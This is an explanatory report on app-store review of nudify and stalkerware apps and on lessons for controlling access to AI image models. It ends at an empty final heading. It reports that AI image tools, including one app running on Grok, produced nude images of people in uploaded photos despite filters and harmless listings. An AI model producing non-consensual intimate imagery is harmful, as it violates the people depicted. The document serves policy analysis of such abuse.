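# App-store removals as a guide to controlling access to AI image models

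## How app review works and what its rules prohibit

Apple's App Store and Google Play are the main stores for smartphone software. In a process called app review, Apple and Google check each app before listing it and can remove it later. Both companies ban nudify apps, which developers market as a way to undress people in photographs. The customer uploads a picture of someone clothed, and an AI model returns a nude version. The result is a non-consensual intimate image, meaning a nude or sexual image of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

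Apple and Google remove apps sold for nudifying photos. They keep the many apps that make or edit almost any kind of picture, even when the AI model behind the app could produce the same nude image. Such a model is called a general-purpose image model, and the same one can power both a nudify app and a holiday-photo editor. Whether the companies that build and distribute these models could control access to them in the same way depends largely on what stores examine, because stores examine apps and a model can reach a user without one.

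### From submission to removal

Review begins when a developer sends Apple a build, which is the version of the software that will run on customers' phones, and a listing, which gives the name, description, screenshots, age rating and developer shown on the store page. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also require the developer to supply a working login or a demonstration mode, explain any feature that is not obvious, and keep the app's servers running during review. The last requirement matters for AI apps that get their images from a remote server, because a reviewer who opened one with the server off would see the app's controls but no images.

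Apple scans each app for malware and other threats to security and privacy, and a human reviewer checks it against the guidelines. Apple says on its *App Review* page that 90% of reviews take less than 24 hours, including the wait. At that pace, a reviewer can read the listing, open the app and try its main functions, but probably could not test an image model with more than a handful of requests. Much of the work is also unrelated to abuse. Apple says that over 40% of unresolved issues concern crashes, placeholder text, missing information and similar faults.

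If the reviewer rejects the app, Apple tells the developer which guidelines it broke. The developer can fix the app and resubmit it, dispute the rejection in writing, book a 30-minute video call with App Review, or appeal to the App Review Board once per rejected submission. If the reviewer approves the app, it can go on sale. Updates and new in-app purchases go through the same review. Apple requires developers to describe each new feature specifically in their notes to the reviewer and rejects generic descriptions. When an update fixes bugs, the developer may leave other problems for the next submission, unless they are legal or safety problems.

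App review applies to the build, the version of the app that a developer submits to Apple. Guideline 2.5.2 bars an app from downloading code that introduces or changes features, which stops a developer from replacing the program itself after approval. The rule doesn't cover images sent from a server, because they are data rather than code. A developer can therefore replace the model on that server or loosen its filter without changing the approved build or triggering a new review.

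Once an app is on sale, Apple relies partly on complaints. Anyone can report that an app breaks the guidelines or raises a safety concern, and Apple may investigate and remove it. Under guidelines revised in June 2026, Apple can also remove an app whose developer has no plan for dealing with content violations, and keep it off the store until the developer demonstrates improvement, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). For egregious or repeated violations, Apple removes the app immediately and expels the developer from the Apple Developer Program, the membership under which developers publish on the store. Expulsion is a much heavier penalty than removal because the developer loses every app in the account.

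In a 16 October 2026 post on its developer news page, Apple reports that in 2025 it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These are the latest official totals, but they are of limited use for judging how well review catches nudify apps. "Safety issues" and "fraud and abuse" cover much more than sexual imagery, and the post doesn't give total submissions or rejections for comparison. A count of blocked apps also doesn't show how many got through.

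### How an image model reaches a user

An app is one of several ways to give people access to an image model. Often the model is hosted, which means it runs on its provider's computers, which receive the user's request and return the result. Other models have open weights, which means anyone can download the model's files and run them, after which the developer has no further control. Developers commonly publish these files on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai where others can download or run models. These routes differ in what an app store can see and in who can refuse a request.

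| Route to the user | What an app store can see | Who can refuse a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| An app that calls a hosted model | The build, the listing, and whatever the server returns during review | The app's developer and the model's provider |
| A website | Nothing | The site's operator, and the model's provider if that is another firm |
| A programming interface, through which other software sends requests to a hosted model | Nothing, unless that software is an app on the store | The model's provider |
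| A model hub | Nothing | The hub, for models that run on its site; for downloads it can only withdraw the file |
| Open weights on the user's own device | Nothing, unless an app on the store contains or loads them | Nobody but the user |

A store therefore sees one route and only a little of two others. Even on the first route, the reviewer sees the app but not the model. Suppose a small developer rents a general-purpose image model from a large provider and builds a photo editor on it. Apple deals with the developer and can hold it responsible for everything in the app, including third-party components, but has no ongoing view of the requests customers send or the pictures they get back. The model's provider can see both, but may never have looked at the store listing that attracted those customers.

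Apple's control of the iPhone is also incomplete. The introduction to its guidelines directs developers who dislike the rules to "the open Internet", which customers can reach through Apple's Safari browser. In the European Union developers can distribute apps through other marketplaces or from their own websites, and in Japan through other marketplaces. Apple still checks those apps in a narrower process that it calls notarization, and it marks which guidelines apply there. In the April 2026 version, the ban on hidden features carried the mark, but the ban on pornography and the general duties to moderate what users post did not. Developers distributing apps outside the App Store therefore still had to disclose their apps' features to Apple, but its rules on sexual material largely did not apply to them.

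### Purpose, capability and safeguards

Rules against a harmful use differ in what the enforcer must prove. Under a purpose test, the enforcer removes a product for what it is marketed to do. The evidence is in the listing and advertisements, which a reviewer can read in a few minutes. Under a capability test, the enforcer removes a product for what it can be made to do, whatever the seller intended, so someone has to run the product and try to misuse it. Under a safeguard test, a capable product may stay if it has working measures against the harmful use, such as a filter that blocks requests to undress a person in an uploaded photograph. The enforcer has to test those measures and decide how often they may fail before they no longer count as working.

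Suppose a photo editor is advertised for changing backgrounds and outfits and runs on an unfiltered general-purpose image model. It passes a purpose test because its seller promises nothing objectionable. If the model will turn an ordinary photograph into a nude, the editor fails both the capability test and the safeguard test. If the developer adds a filter that stops nearly every such request, the editor passes a reasonable safeguard test but still fails a strict capability test, because a determined user will sometimes get past the filter.

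That example partly explains why no store enforces a strict capability test against image tools. Few filters stop every attempt, so the test would probably remove general image apps from the store along with the nudify apps. A purpose test is easy to apply and spares ordinary products, but a seller can escape it by rewording the app's store page. The safeguard test is the hardest to apply because it requires the most work from a reviewer, who has less than a day.

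### Apple's rules, before and after October 2026

Apple's basic prohibition is guideline 1.1.4, which bars "overtly sexual or pornographic material", defined as explicit descriptions or displays meant to arouse. Apple has never claimed that its content rules are very precise, and its introduction to the guidelines borrows a Supreme Court justice's remark about knowing the thing when he saw it. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran App Review and wrote its guidelines, as saying that he kept the rules "gray on purpose" so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors could not argue their way around the text. He adds the condition that the reviewer has to tell the developer what was wrong. Otherwise, a developer may lose an account for misreading a rule that Apple left vague.

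Guideline 1.1.4 is hard to apply to AI tools because Apple wrote it about content that an app includes, and an image generator includes no pornography until a user requests it. In its October post, Apple interprets the ban broadly, as covering "apps that generate nudity or sexually explicit imagery", and gives nudification apps as its example. Read literally, that wording would ban apps for what they can generate, including any general image tool with an unreliable filter. Apple does not enforce it that way, or far fewer such tools would be on sale. In practice, Apple seems to judge apps by their purpose, applying 1.1.4 to those that advertise undressing and guideline 1.2 to other image tools.

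Guideline 1.2 began as a rule for apps where users post things to each other. Apple requires the developer of such an app to filter objectionable material, let users report it, respond to reports promptly, block abusive users, and publish contact details. These duties form a modest safeguard test, since a developer can pass it with a filter that performs badly. The April 2026 text also contained a provision that doesn't fit neatly into any of the tests. Apple reserved the right to remove, without notice, apps that "end up being used primarily for pornographic content" or for the objectification of real people. Removal under this provision depends on how customers use the app, whatever its listing promised. This may be the most sensible of the standards, but a store is badly placed to apply it because the records of customer use are on the developer's servers.

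On 16 October 2026 Apple revised guideline 1.2, added guideline 2.5.19 and amended the introduction to its legal section. The changes followed a year of critical press and two reports from a watchdog group, in January and April, as recounted in *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026). The revised guideline 1.2 covers apps that let users "create, generate, upload, share, or otherwise contribute content", including "AI content creation apps", and now lists non-consensual intimate imagery among the problems such apps present. The developer of an image generator therefore has the same duties as the operator of a social network, and is responsible for what users make as well as what they post. MacRumors' *New App Store Rules Target AI Deepfakes and Nudify Apps* (2026) suggests that the wording could be aimed at general tools such as Grok, the chatbot from Elon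 Musk's company xAI.

Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, found that Apple's news post and its revised guideline do not match exactly, so the strictness of the rule depends on which text one reads. In the post, Apple writes that apps "must proactively prevent and remove" non-consensual intimate images. The guideline keeps the substance of the four familiar duties. It also states that Apple may find a breach of its Developer Code of Conduct if a developer lacks "appropriate safeguards" or leaves known violations uncorrected "after notice".

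Two phrases in that wording limit its reach. The duty to filter material "before it is posted" suits a social network, but a person who makes a nude image of a classmate and saves it to a phone has posted nothing. It is therefore uncertain whether the duty applies when the harm begins. The guideline does now name apps that let users "generate" content, so Apple could reasonably read the duty to include generation. The second phrase is "after notice". A developer who has some safeguards but lets violations through risks little until somebody finds and reports them, so the rule in effect depends on outside testers, and Apple does not appoint any.

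Apple also left "appropriate" undefined. For a filter on a general-purpose image model, the difference between letting through one in ten attempts at misuse and one in ten thousand matters a great deal, but the four duties set no acceptable rate. Perhaps a number would become outdated, or developers would learn from it exactly how little they need to do. Shoemaker's defence of gray rules applies here as well. But without a number, an outsider who finds a way past a filter cannot show from the text alone that the app has broken the rule.

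Guideline 2.5.19 covers bait-and-switch apps, whose developers show reviewers a harmless product and turn on a prohibited function after approval. Apple already banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" under guideline 2.3.1, and it presents the new guideline as a clarification of that policy. The penalty is removal of the app and expulsion from the developer programme. According to *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026), a report on the Japanese technology site すまほん!!, concealing undocumented features in an app's code, for example by obfuscating it, is also grounds for removal and expulsion under the new guideline.

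These rules do not test an app's purpose, capability or safeguards. A developer could break guideline 2.5.19 by hiding something as harmless as a chess game. The rule matters here because a purpose test depends on a truthful listing, and the ban on disguise requires the listing to match the product. A neighbouring provision on misleading marketing also covers promotion "within or outside of the App Store", so an advertisement on a social network can count against an app whose store page is accurate. Tsai, a Mac developer who has long followed App Review, criticises Apple for responding with stronger rules when it concedes that the conduct already broke the existing ones. He thinks review can police this kind of deception only after the fact, which seems right given how much an app can change from the server side. A clearer prohibition helps Apple justify a removal but does little to help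 a reviewer find the hidden function.

The third amendment goes furthest. Apple now says it will both remove apps from the App Store and block their alternative distribution if they aid human trafficking or child exploitation, a category in which it includes child sexual abuse material. For non-consensual intimate images of adults, the post mentions removal from the App Store and, if a developer has deceived reviewers, expulsion from the programme, but no block on alternative distribution.

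### Google's rules

Google Play has the clearest purpose test in either rulebook. Its sexual content policy prohibits apps that degrade or objectify people, and gives as an example apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". Google added this language after a spate of crude nudify apps in 2020 and 2021, according to *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google’s rules*, a news article that traces the history of the policy. Because the policy covers claims, it also bans the many joke apps that cannot do what they advertise, however their developers label them. Google kept this approach in its further guidance for AI apps in June 2024. Bawaba AI's *New policies from Google for regulating AI generated apps* reports that an app advertised as able to undress people may be removed from the store whether or not it can do so.

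A reviewer can apply that rule without running the app, which helps when time is short. The rule also makes it harder for customers to find nudify apps through a store's search box, because the listings cannot say what the apps do. It does not stop an app that can produce nude images but doesn't mention this in its listing.

Google has a second rule for such apps. The same policy bars apps that "distribute non-consensual sexual content", and according to *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google's rules*, Google added a line in 2023 extending this to material created with AI. The rule applies to what an app produces, however the app is marketed. Read literally, it comes close to banning any app that can produce such material, and the article argues on that basis that it prohibits Grok. If a single such image breaks the rule, almost any general image tool could violate it. Someone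 would have to measure how often an app produces these images if Google means to bar only apps that do so routinely.

Google's separate policy on AI-generated content is a test of an app's safeguards. According to Luo's summary of the 2024 guidance in *Google Play tightens rules on AI apps*, developers of AI apps must prevent them from generating sexual, violent or otherwise restricted material and must give users a way to report offensive output. Google goes further than Apple's four duties in one respect, by also requiring developers to test their AI tools rigorously for user safety. Developers are best able to do this testing because they can send a model thousands of requests before release and read the results. However, the store is then relying on tests run by developers whose own apps will be removed if the results are bad.

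## Spying apps: an earlier attempt to separate harmful marketing from ordinary use

Stalkerware is software that lets one person secretly monitor another's phone, often a partner's. Before nudify apps became a problem for Google, it was already trying to remove apps sold for this purpose while keeping others that worked in much the same way. An app that reports a phone's location to someone else can help a parent find a child, but it can also tell a violent husband that his wife has gone to a shelter. Because the code may be identical in both cases, Google has relied heavily on what developers say their apps are for.

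### Overt spyware and dual-use apps

Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues published the first in-depth study of these apps, *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, in 2018. They searched the web and the app stores with phrases an abuser might type, used the search engines' suggestions to find more phrases, and sorted the results with machine learning. They found several hundred apps suited to spying on a partner. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were dual-use apps, which had a legitimate purpose such as child safety or recovering a stolen phone. The anti-virus and anti-spyware tools they tested all failed to detect the dual-use apps as a threat.

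Chatterjee and colleagues found that some developers of dual-use apps promoted partner surveillance in advertisements, on blogs and through customer support. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) cites a content analysis in which Molnar and Harkin found that several apps advertised for monitoring children were also promoted for spying on partners. A reviewer who read only the store listing could easily miss the promotion of partner surveillance.

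### Finding suspect apps from installation records

Searching by phrase finds only the kinds of abuse a researcher already knows to look for. Roundy, Mendelberg and colleagues, in *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks* (2020), looked instead at which apps people install together. They wanted to find what they called creepware, meaning apps whose main use is to help non-experts attack other people by spying, harassment or impersonation. The security company Norton gave them anonymised records from more than 50 million Android devices, and they treated an app as suspect if it appeared unusually often on phones with known spyware.

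Their algorithm, CreepRank, started from 18 covert surveillance apps that Chatterjee's group had identified. It gave each of these a score of 1 and every other app a score of 0. It then gave each phone the highest score of any app on it, and gave each app the average score of the phones it was installed on. It rescaled the app scores and repeated the process ten times, by which point the ranking had settled. Repeating the process allowed scores to reach apps that never shared a phone with the original 18 but regularly appeared beside apps that did.

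A plain average can overrate rare apps. An app found on only two phones would get a perfect score if both happened to carry spyware. The researchers therefore assumed at the outset that almost every app is innocent. In the simplest version of the method, if an app appears on *n* phones and *k* of them carry known spyware, its score is about (*k* + 0.09) / (*n* + 185) instead of *k* / *n*. The app on two phones then scores about 1%, while an app on 2,000 phones, half of them with spyware, scores about 46%. This correction provided most of the method's value, raising the number of apps in the top 1,000 that were related to attacking people or defending against attacks from 143 to 857.

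Four people had sorted those 1,000 apps by hand, using their titles, store descriptions and other details. The largest group, 372 apps, was for surveillance. Others faked text messages, flooded a victim's phone with texts, or taught hacking. Another 42 were defensive tools.

Roundy and colleagues reported 1,095 apps to Google, which decided that 813 of them, about three-quarters, broke its existing policies and removed them. This suggests that Google had more difficulty finding such apps than justifying their removal. The figures cover every kind of creepware, however, so they don't give a removal rate for spying apps alone.

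Google seems to have been unprepared for the report. "It felt like they didn't really know what to do with them," Kevin Roundy told a reporter, in a story summarised on Slashdot in May 2020. By then, new apps with openly abusive purposes had got past Google's automated checks. The previous summer, Google had removed seven spying apps after the security company Avast reported them. Google told Fortune (2019) that it used both automation and "a team of experts" to review apps before listing them, but in both cases outsiders found apps that this review had let through.

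### The 2020 policy and its exemption

In September 2020, Google announced a stalkerware policy that would take effect on 1 October. According to Security Magazine, the first version barred apps from tracking a spouse without that person's knowledge or permission "unless a persistent notification is displayed". Google's revised *Developer Program Policy* (2020) removed that exception. The only surveillance apps it allows are those "exclusively designed and marketed" for parents to track their children or for companies to manage devices, and nobody may use them to track a spouse, even with the spouse's consent.

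The permitted apps also may not present themselves as secret surveillance tools or hide what they do. While running, they must show a notification and an icon that clearly identifies them. They may not link to a non-compliant version hosted outside the store.

The exemption is a purpose test, and the notification is a safeguard test that is unusually easy to apply. A reviewer can install the app and see whether the notification appears, which is far easier than testing an image model's filter. The notification also works because stalkerware runs on the victim's own phone, where the victim may see it. A nudify app runs on the phone of the person doing the harm, and the person in the photograph may have no connection with that phone, so no equivalent warning could reach them.

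Privacy International objected in *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification* (2020) that the exempt apps were "technically identical" to stalkerware, and that an abuser could use them in the same way. Instead of relying on developers' goodwill, it wanted Google to build protections into Android based on what apps can do, which would have moved Google towards a capability test.

Later evidence suggests that such protections are hard to design. *Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) examined 8,428 stalkerware files to see whether Android's successive privacy changes had taken away any of the apps' functions, and found little sign that they had. Android 11, for example, narrowed apps' access to phone numbers, but 136 of the 335 samples built for that version or later still logged calls. Android asks the phone's user for permission, but the person who installs stalkerware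 and answers those requests is often the abuser. Some functions are also hard to withdraw. Stalkerware reads the screen through an Android service for people with disabilities, and restricting that service would hurt the people who depend on it. The study predates Android 14, which brought stricter controls on apps from outside the store.

Google's *Policy announcement* (2022) later added to the policy by requiring every monitoring app to carry a label in its code declaring what it is and to disclose the monitoring in its store description. According to Google, reviewers compare the declared category, such as child monitoring, with the category in the description, and Google's security scanner, Play Protect, then warns the phone's user that a monitoring app is present. The warning is an improvement because it comes from Google rather than the app. The comparison is weaker because the developer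 writes both the label and the description, so an app built for spying on partners will pass if its developer describes it as child monitoring in both.

*Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) describes the line between stalkerware and permitted dual-use apps on Google Play as still evolving. It gives Google Maps as an example of a dual-use app that does more than the policy requires. Google sends monthly reminder emails to everyone involved in location sharing, so a person whose partner secretly turned it on may find out.

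### New labels and other outlets

Sellers of spying software had learned to change how they marketed it well before Google's policy. In 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted the makers of StealthGenie, a spyware app. Maier and colleagues report that the case appears to have led some vendors to stop advertising to people with "cheating partners" and start advertising the monitoring of children or employees, much the same two purposes that Google later exempted.

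Roundy's group saw similar changes on Google Play. One app called "Family Locator for Android" had previously been "GirlFriend Cell Tracker". Comparing installation data from 2017 with data from 2018 and 2019, the researchers found that a growing share of surveillance apps were marketed for child safety. They thought developers might be responding to Google's stricter enforcement, though the data don't show whether these were old apps with new descriptions or new apps that really were for parents. Developers had also begun calling apps for flooding a victim with messages "text repeaters", which made them harder for both abusers and Google to find.

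Advertising followed the same pattern. In July 2020 Google banned advertisements for products marketed for spying on people without their consent, but exempted private investigators and products for parents monitoring under-age children. Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware advertising ban by Google a welcome, if incomplete, step* (2020) warned that stalkerware and parental monitoring could be hard to distinguish. According to TechRadar, TechCrunch later found stalkerware advertisements that relied on the exemptions for monitoring children and employees. Google took down the advertisements, but the apps remained available, presumably because they had never been on Google Play.

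Some sellers advertised in the store without having an app there. *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews* (2024) describes advertisements for spying services posted as user reviews on apps in categories as unrelated as books and dating, often with similarly formatted email addresses. Google removed the reviews when the researchers reported them. A check of developers' listings would not have caught these advertisements, since the developers had not written them.

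The larger market is outside the store. Jadhav and colleagues write that the 2020 ban forced stalkerware developers to use other app stores and direct downloads, but they did not measure that movement, and their figures are only loosely consistent with it. About 79% of their files first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, in 2020 or later. But this is the date somebody first uploaded the file, which may be long after its release. Half of the files were first uploaded after 2022, although the researchers say the collection ended in December 2022.

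Maier and colleagues show more clearly how the two markets differ. In 2024 they compared 20 parental-control apps from Google Play with 20 that customers had to download from the vendor's own website. They found the second group by searching the web with phrases a parent might use, so all 40 were at least nominally products for parents.

| What the researchers found | Apps from vendors' websites | Apps from Google Play |
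|---|---|---|
| App hides behind a false name | 17 of 20 | None |
| No features specific to parental control, such as time limits | 5 of 20 | None |
| Advertises monitoring of social media apps | All 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Reminders or other visible signs of monitoring | Largely absent | 17 of 20 |

Many of the false names imitated parts of the phone's software, such as "Settings". Twelve of the website apps were promoted for monitoring dating apps, whose users must be at least 18, so it's hard to believe that their vendors had only parents in mind. A list of technical traces used to detect stalkerware matched eight of them. It also matched some apps on Google Play, but it doesn't distinguish stalkerware from dual-use apps, so those matches are weak evidence of the developers' intentions.

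The comparison suggests that Google's rules affect what its customers can get, although vendors who depend on secrecy may have chosen to sell elsewhere. It also shows that bypassing the store takes little effort. The researchers found 44 Android apps that were not on Google Play. In two other cases, the parent's half of a product was on Google Play, but the half that goes on the child's phone was available only from the vendor. A leak in May 2024 exposed almost 2.4 million email addresses from the databases of one vendor in the website group.

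Google has some power over apps it doesn't list, because Play Protect scans them on the phone. Play Protect detected 13 of the 20 website apps. But the person installing the app usually controls the phone at that moment and can override a warning.

### Evidence from outside the listing

Google's purpose test was most useful against developers who openly advertised spying. It did much less about dual-use apps, which accounted for most of the problem Chatterjee's group had found. Two years after the stalkerware policy, *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) still described apps with legitimate uses, such as locating children, as easy to find on Google Play and easy for abusers to repurpose. Removing all of them would have taken a working product away from many parents.

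Installation records can help to separate such apps because they show what else customers installed. Roundy's group found that many apps marketed for child safety were most distinctively installed alongside apps clearly meant for spying on partners. One, the most common full-surveillance app in the top 1,000, had a listing that focused on children but was often installed with apps whose titles mentioned cheating spouses or boyfriends. The researchers also used the records to correct their own reading of a listing. They had first classed an app that blocks text messages as a defence against harassment, but then found that people typically installed it with apps for sending harassing messages.

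Data on which apps people install together would be a poor basis for removing an app automatically. An app for cashing cheques ranked as suspect because people installed it alongside tools for credit-card fraud, although its developers apparently meant no harm. The data would be better used to choose which apps to test. For face-swap apps, a later dual-use case, a store could look for those that people install unusually often alongside known nudify apps, then have a reviewer try to misuse them. The method would miss anyone who used a nudify website instead, since visiting a website leaves no installation record.

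## Apps that undress people: three investigations in 2026

Apple and Google have usually removed apps that undress people after an outsider sent them a list, much as Google did with spying apps. In 2024 Apple removed three deepfake apps after reporters at the technology news site 404 Media gave it links to the apps and their advertisements. Members of Congress from both parties then wrote to Apple, welcoming the removals but objecting that it had not found the apps itself. Google also showed promoted results for undressing apps to people who searched for them in 2024, although its advertising rules banned such promotions, according to 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*.

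The Tech Transparency Project published much longer lists in 2026. It searched both stores in January, April and October, installed the apps it found and tried to undress the person in a photograph with each one. Its parent organisation, the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, says in *TTP Report* (2026) that it uses research, litigation and "aggressive communications" to expose misconduct, so the project's headlines are meant to put pressure on the companies. But Apple or Google could easily repeat the tests, and after the January report each company removed more than two dozen of the listed apps.

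The project uses the term "nudify app" more broadly than the stores do. It counts any app that can show a clothed woman naked, partly naked, or in a bikini or other minimal clothing, however the app is advertised. Its counts therefore include both apps sold for undressing people and dual-use apps.

### January: 64 apps

The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* appeared on 27 January, when regulators in several countries were investigating Grok for undressing women and children on X. The researchers searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens more apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had given them.

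All the photographs showed AI-generated women. If an app made images or videos, the researchers uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her. If it swapped faces, they tried to put a clothed woman's face on a nude body. They used only free features. Some apps had none, and the project counted those without a completed test if their home screens offered templates for undressing people.

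The project found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store (some press reports say 48). Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. The analytics firm AppMagic put their combined lifetime downloads at 705 million and their revenue at $117 million.

Several of the apps had listings that would have passed a purpose test. One video generator with more than 10 million downloads offered talking avatars and dance clips, and its terms of service banned sexually explicit content, but it readily produced a nude video. A dress-up app, also with more than 10 million downloads, detected that it had made a nude image and blurred it, but let the user tap to see it. The iPhone version of another app refused a request that the Android version carried out, so the developer evidently had a working filter but had not used it in both versions.

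Both companies asked the project for its list of apps and declined its request for comment. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps and warned other developers that their apps could be removed. The project counted 27 removals by Apple and 31 by Google. Each company had taken down a little over half of the apps the project had found in its store.

### April: search suggestions and advertisements

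The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published on 15 April, examined how customers found the apps. The researchers used an iPhone and an Android phone with new accounts and searched for seven terms: "nudify", "undress", "deepfake", "deepnude", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW" (NSFW means "not safe for work"). They tested the first ten apps for each term, including advertisements, with the same kinds of pictures as in January.

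The searches returned 46 different apps on the App Store, 18 of which could undress a woman, and 49 on Google Play, 20 of which could. Most of the searches were for this kind of app, so the rate of about 40% in each store is weak evidence about image apps in general.

The researchers also recorded each store's autocomplete suggestions. Apple suggested nothing for "nudify", but its suggestions for other terms led to nine apps that could undress people, while Google's led to two. An advertisement for one of these apps was the top result in three of the Apple searches. Apple sells and places the advertisements in its store, so it had accepted money to promote an app that its rules appear to prohibit. Two Google Play searches showed a scrolling row of advertisements for dozens of apps, many of them openly pornographic. One app offered a template labelled as removing clothes from a photograph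 of a real person, the kind of claim Google's policy explicitly bans.

According to AppMagic, the apps from this round had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue. Apple removed 15 of them and Google removed seven. Apple declined to comment, and neither company answered the project's questions about how the apps had passed review or why the stores' search functions pointed to them. Google's spokesman said the company investigates when people report violations and that its enforcement was continuing.

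The project left Grok out of its tally because Grok's own app refused to undress the women in the project's test pictures. But a small chat app on the App Store, which told users that Grok's owner xAI might process their images, produced a partly nude picture. Its developer confirmed that the app ran on Grok and said "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He then tightened the app's moderation, changed its name and raised its age rating. Apple could remove such an app, but the next developer to rent the same model might make the same mistake. If xAI had filtered images before sending them to outside developers, it would have prevented the problem in both apps.

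### October: accounts for a 13-year-old

The third investigation, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), tested what a young teenager could access. The researchers opened two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy in the United States. They turned on parental controls for one Apple account and one Google account. These controls limited him to apps rated suitable for his age and required a parent's approval for downloads and purchases. Neither company required or suggested the controls during account setup.

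They repeated April's seven searches and added seven more: "AI video generator", "AI photo to video", "AI clothes", "AI try on", "AI photo editor", "AI body editor" and "AI kiss". They then tested the first 15 apps returned for each. Both companies now blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple also blocked "AI NSFW". The remaining searches led the four accounts to 135 different apps that met the project's definition. Both companies also showed advertisements for such apps to the boy.

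EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that parental controls reduced the number of these apps a test account could reach on the App Store from 61 to 24. On Google Play, the account with controls reached 51 apps and the one without them reached 47, a difference that probably reflects variation in search results. On both stores, the researchers acted as the parent and approved the downloads that an app's age rating allowed, so a more suspicious parent might have stopped some of them.

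By 28 September Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six. Apple announced the rule changes of 16 October three days after the project asked it for comment and three days before the report came out. It told the project that it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review. That reply doesn't cover apps whose ordinary editing tools will undress someone on request, which the researchers had found repeatedly in January and April. Google's spokesman said the store doesn't permit apps that "allow users to nudify images of people". Taken literally, this is a test of what an app can do, and enforcing it would have meant removing far more than six apps from this list.

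### Why the totals do not show growth

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the apps | Search results and a list from CNBC | First 10 results for 7 terms, and suggested searches | First 15 results for 14 terms, some of them blocked |
| Apps counted | 64 | 18 on the App Store and 20 on Google Play, before suggested searches | 135 |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
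| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removed by Apple | 27 | 15 | 25 |
| Removed by Google | 31 | 7 | 6 |

Each total in the table covers the whole life of whichever apps the project found on that occasion. Revenue rises more than thirtyfold between the last two columns, but this doesn't mean that revenue from undressing apps grew that much in six months. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the drop from 705 million to 483 million almost certainly came from counting different apps. The sample changed even more between April and October.

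Of the seven terms the project had used in April, only three still worked, "face swap" and "adult AI" in both stores and "AI NSFW" only on Google Play. The other seven working searches were new, and most of them describe ordinary products. Someone brightening a holiday picture may well search for "AI photo editor", and the first 15 results probably include some of the store's most popular editors. The project also looked further down each list than in April and used two accounts per store. In the earlier rounds it had tested only free features, but in October it also tested some paid ones.

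Most of the increase in downloads and revenue between January and October must have come from the project adding much bigger apps. In January the average app on the list had about 11 million downloads and $1.8 million in revenue. At those averages, 135 apps would have had roughly 1.5 billion downloads and $250 million in revenue. The October totals were higher by about 4 billion downloads and $3.65 billion, so the larger number of apps leaves more than 90% of the revenue unexplained. Growth since January could explain only a little of the rest, since January's apps had earned only $117 million since their release.

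Widely used general editors are the most likely explanation. Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026) reports that the 135 apps included conventional photo editors, and that the totals cover all uses of each app. The $3.9 billion therefore includes subscriptions from people who only made ordinary edits, such as removing a lamp post from a picture. The averages don't show how much came from editors and how much from successful face-swap apps or video generators, but they do rule out treating the whole sum as income from undressing people.

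The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue, on which Apple and Google earn a commission. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, goes further than the project did and describes it as revenue that Apple and Google made from nudify apps.

The count of apps is uncertain for a different reason. According to EconoTimes, the project did not say how many of the 135 apps could produce full nudity and how many could only add a bikini or lingerie, and Apple objected to calling some of the editing apps nudification tools. A developer had made a similar objection in April, arguing that swimwear isn't sexual content. The objection is reasonable for customers trying on swimwear but much weaker when somebody uses the tool on a classmate's photograph, and an app cannot easily distinguish the two uses. Google's rules seem closer to the project's view, because they bar sexually suggestive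 poses by people who are "minimally clothed" as well as nude.

### Age ratings written by the developer

Parental controls can only block an app that has the right age rating, and Apple and Google both calculate ratings from information that developers supply about their own apps. A developer who doesn't mention that an editor can make nude images, or doesn't know, will get a rating for a harmless editor. Google's labels for monitoring apps have the same weakness.

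In April the project found 31 apps that could undress people and had ratings suitable for minors. Radar Digital reports that in October some apps that produced nudity had ratings for children as young as four or nine. One face-swap app found in January was open to all ages on Google Play but restricted to users aged 17 and over on the App Store, although both versions put a woman's face on a nude body without a warning.

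Google's spokesman responded in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play. But Google still decides whether to test an app against its rating. Purchases were another weak point. EconoTimes reports that when the researchers paid for features with gift cards, the linked parent accounts received no alert. Apple said that those purchases should have required approval and that it was investigating.

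Some developers responded to the reports by raising their apps' age ratings. This may keep the apps away from schoolchildren, and many of the known cases involve pupils targeting classmates. But it doesn't protect a woman whose adult colleague uses the same app, because an age rating restricts who may use an app without requiring consent from the person in the picture.

### What removal changed

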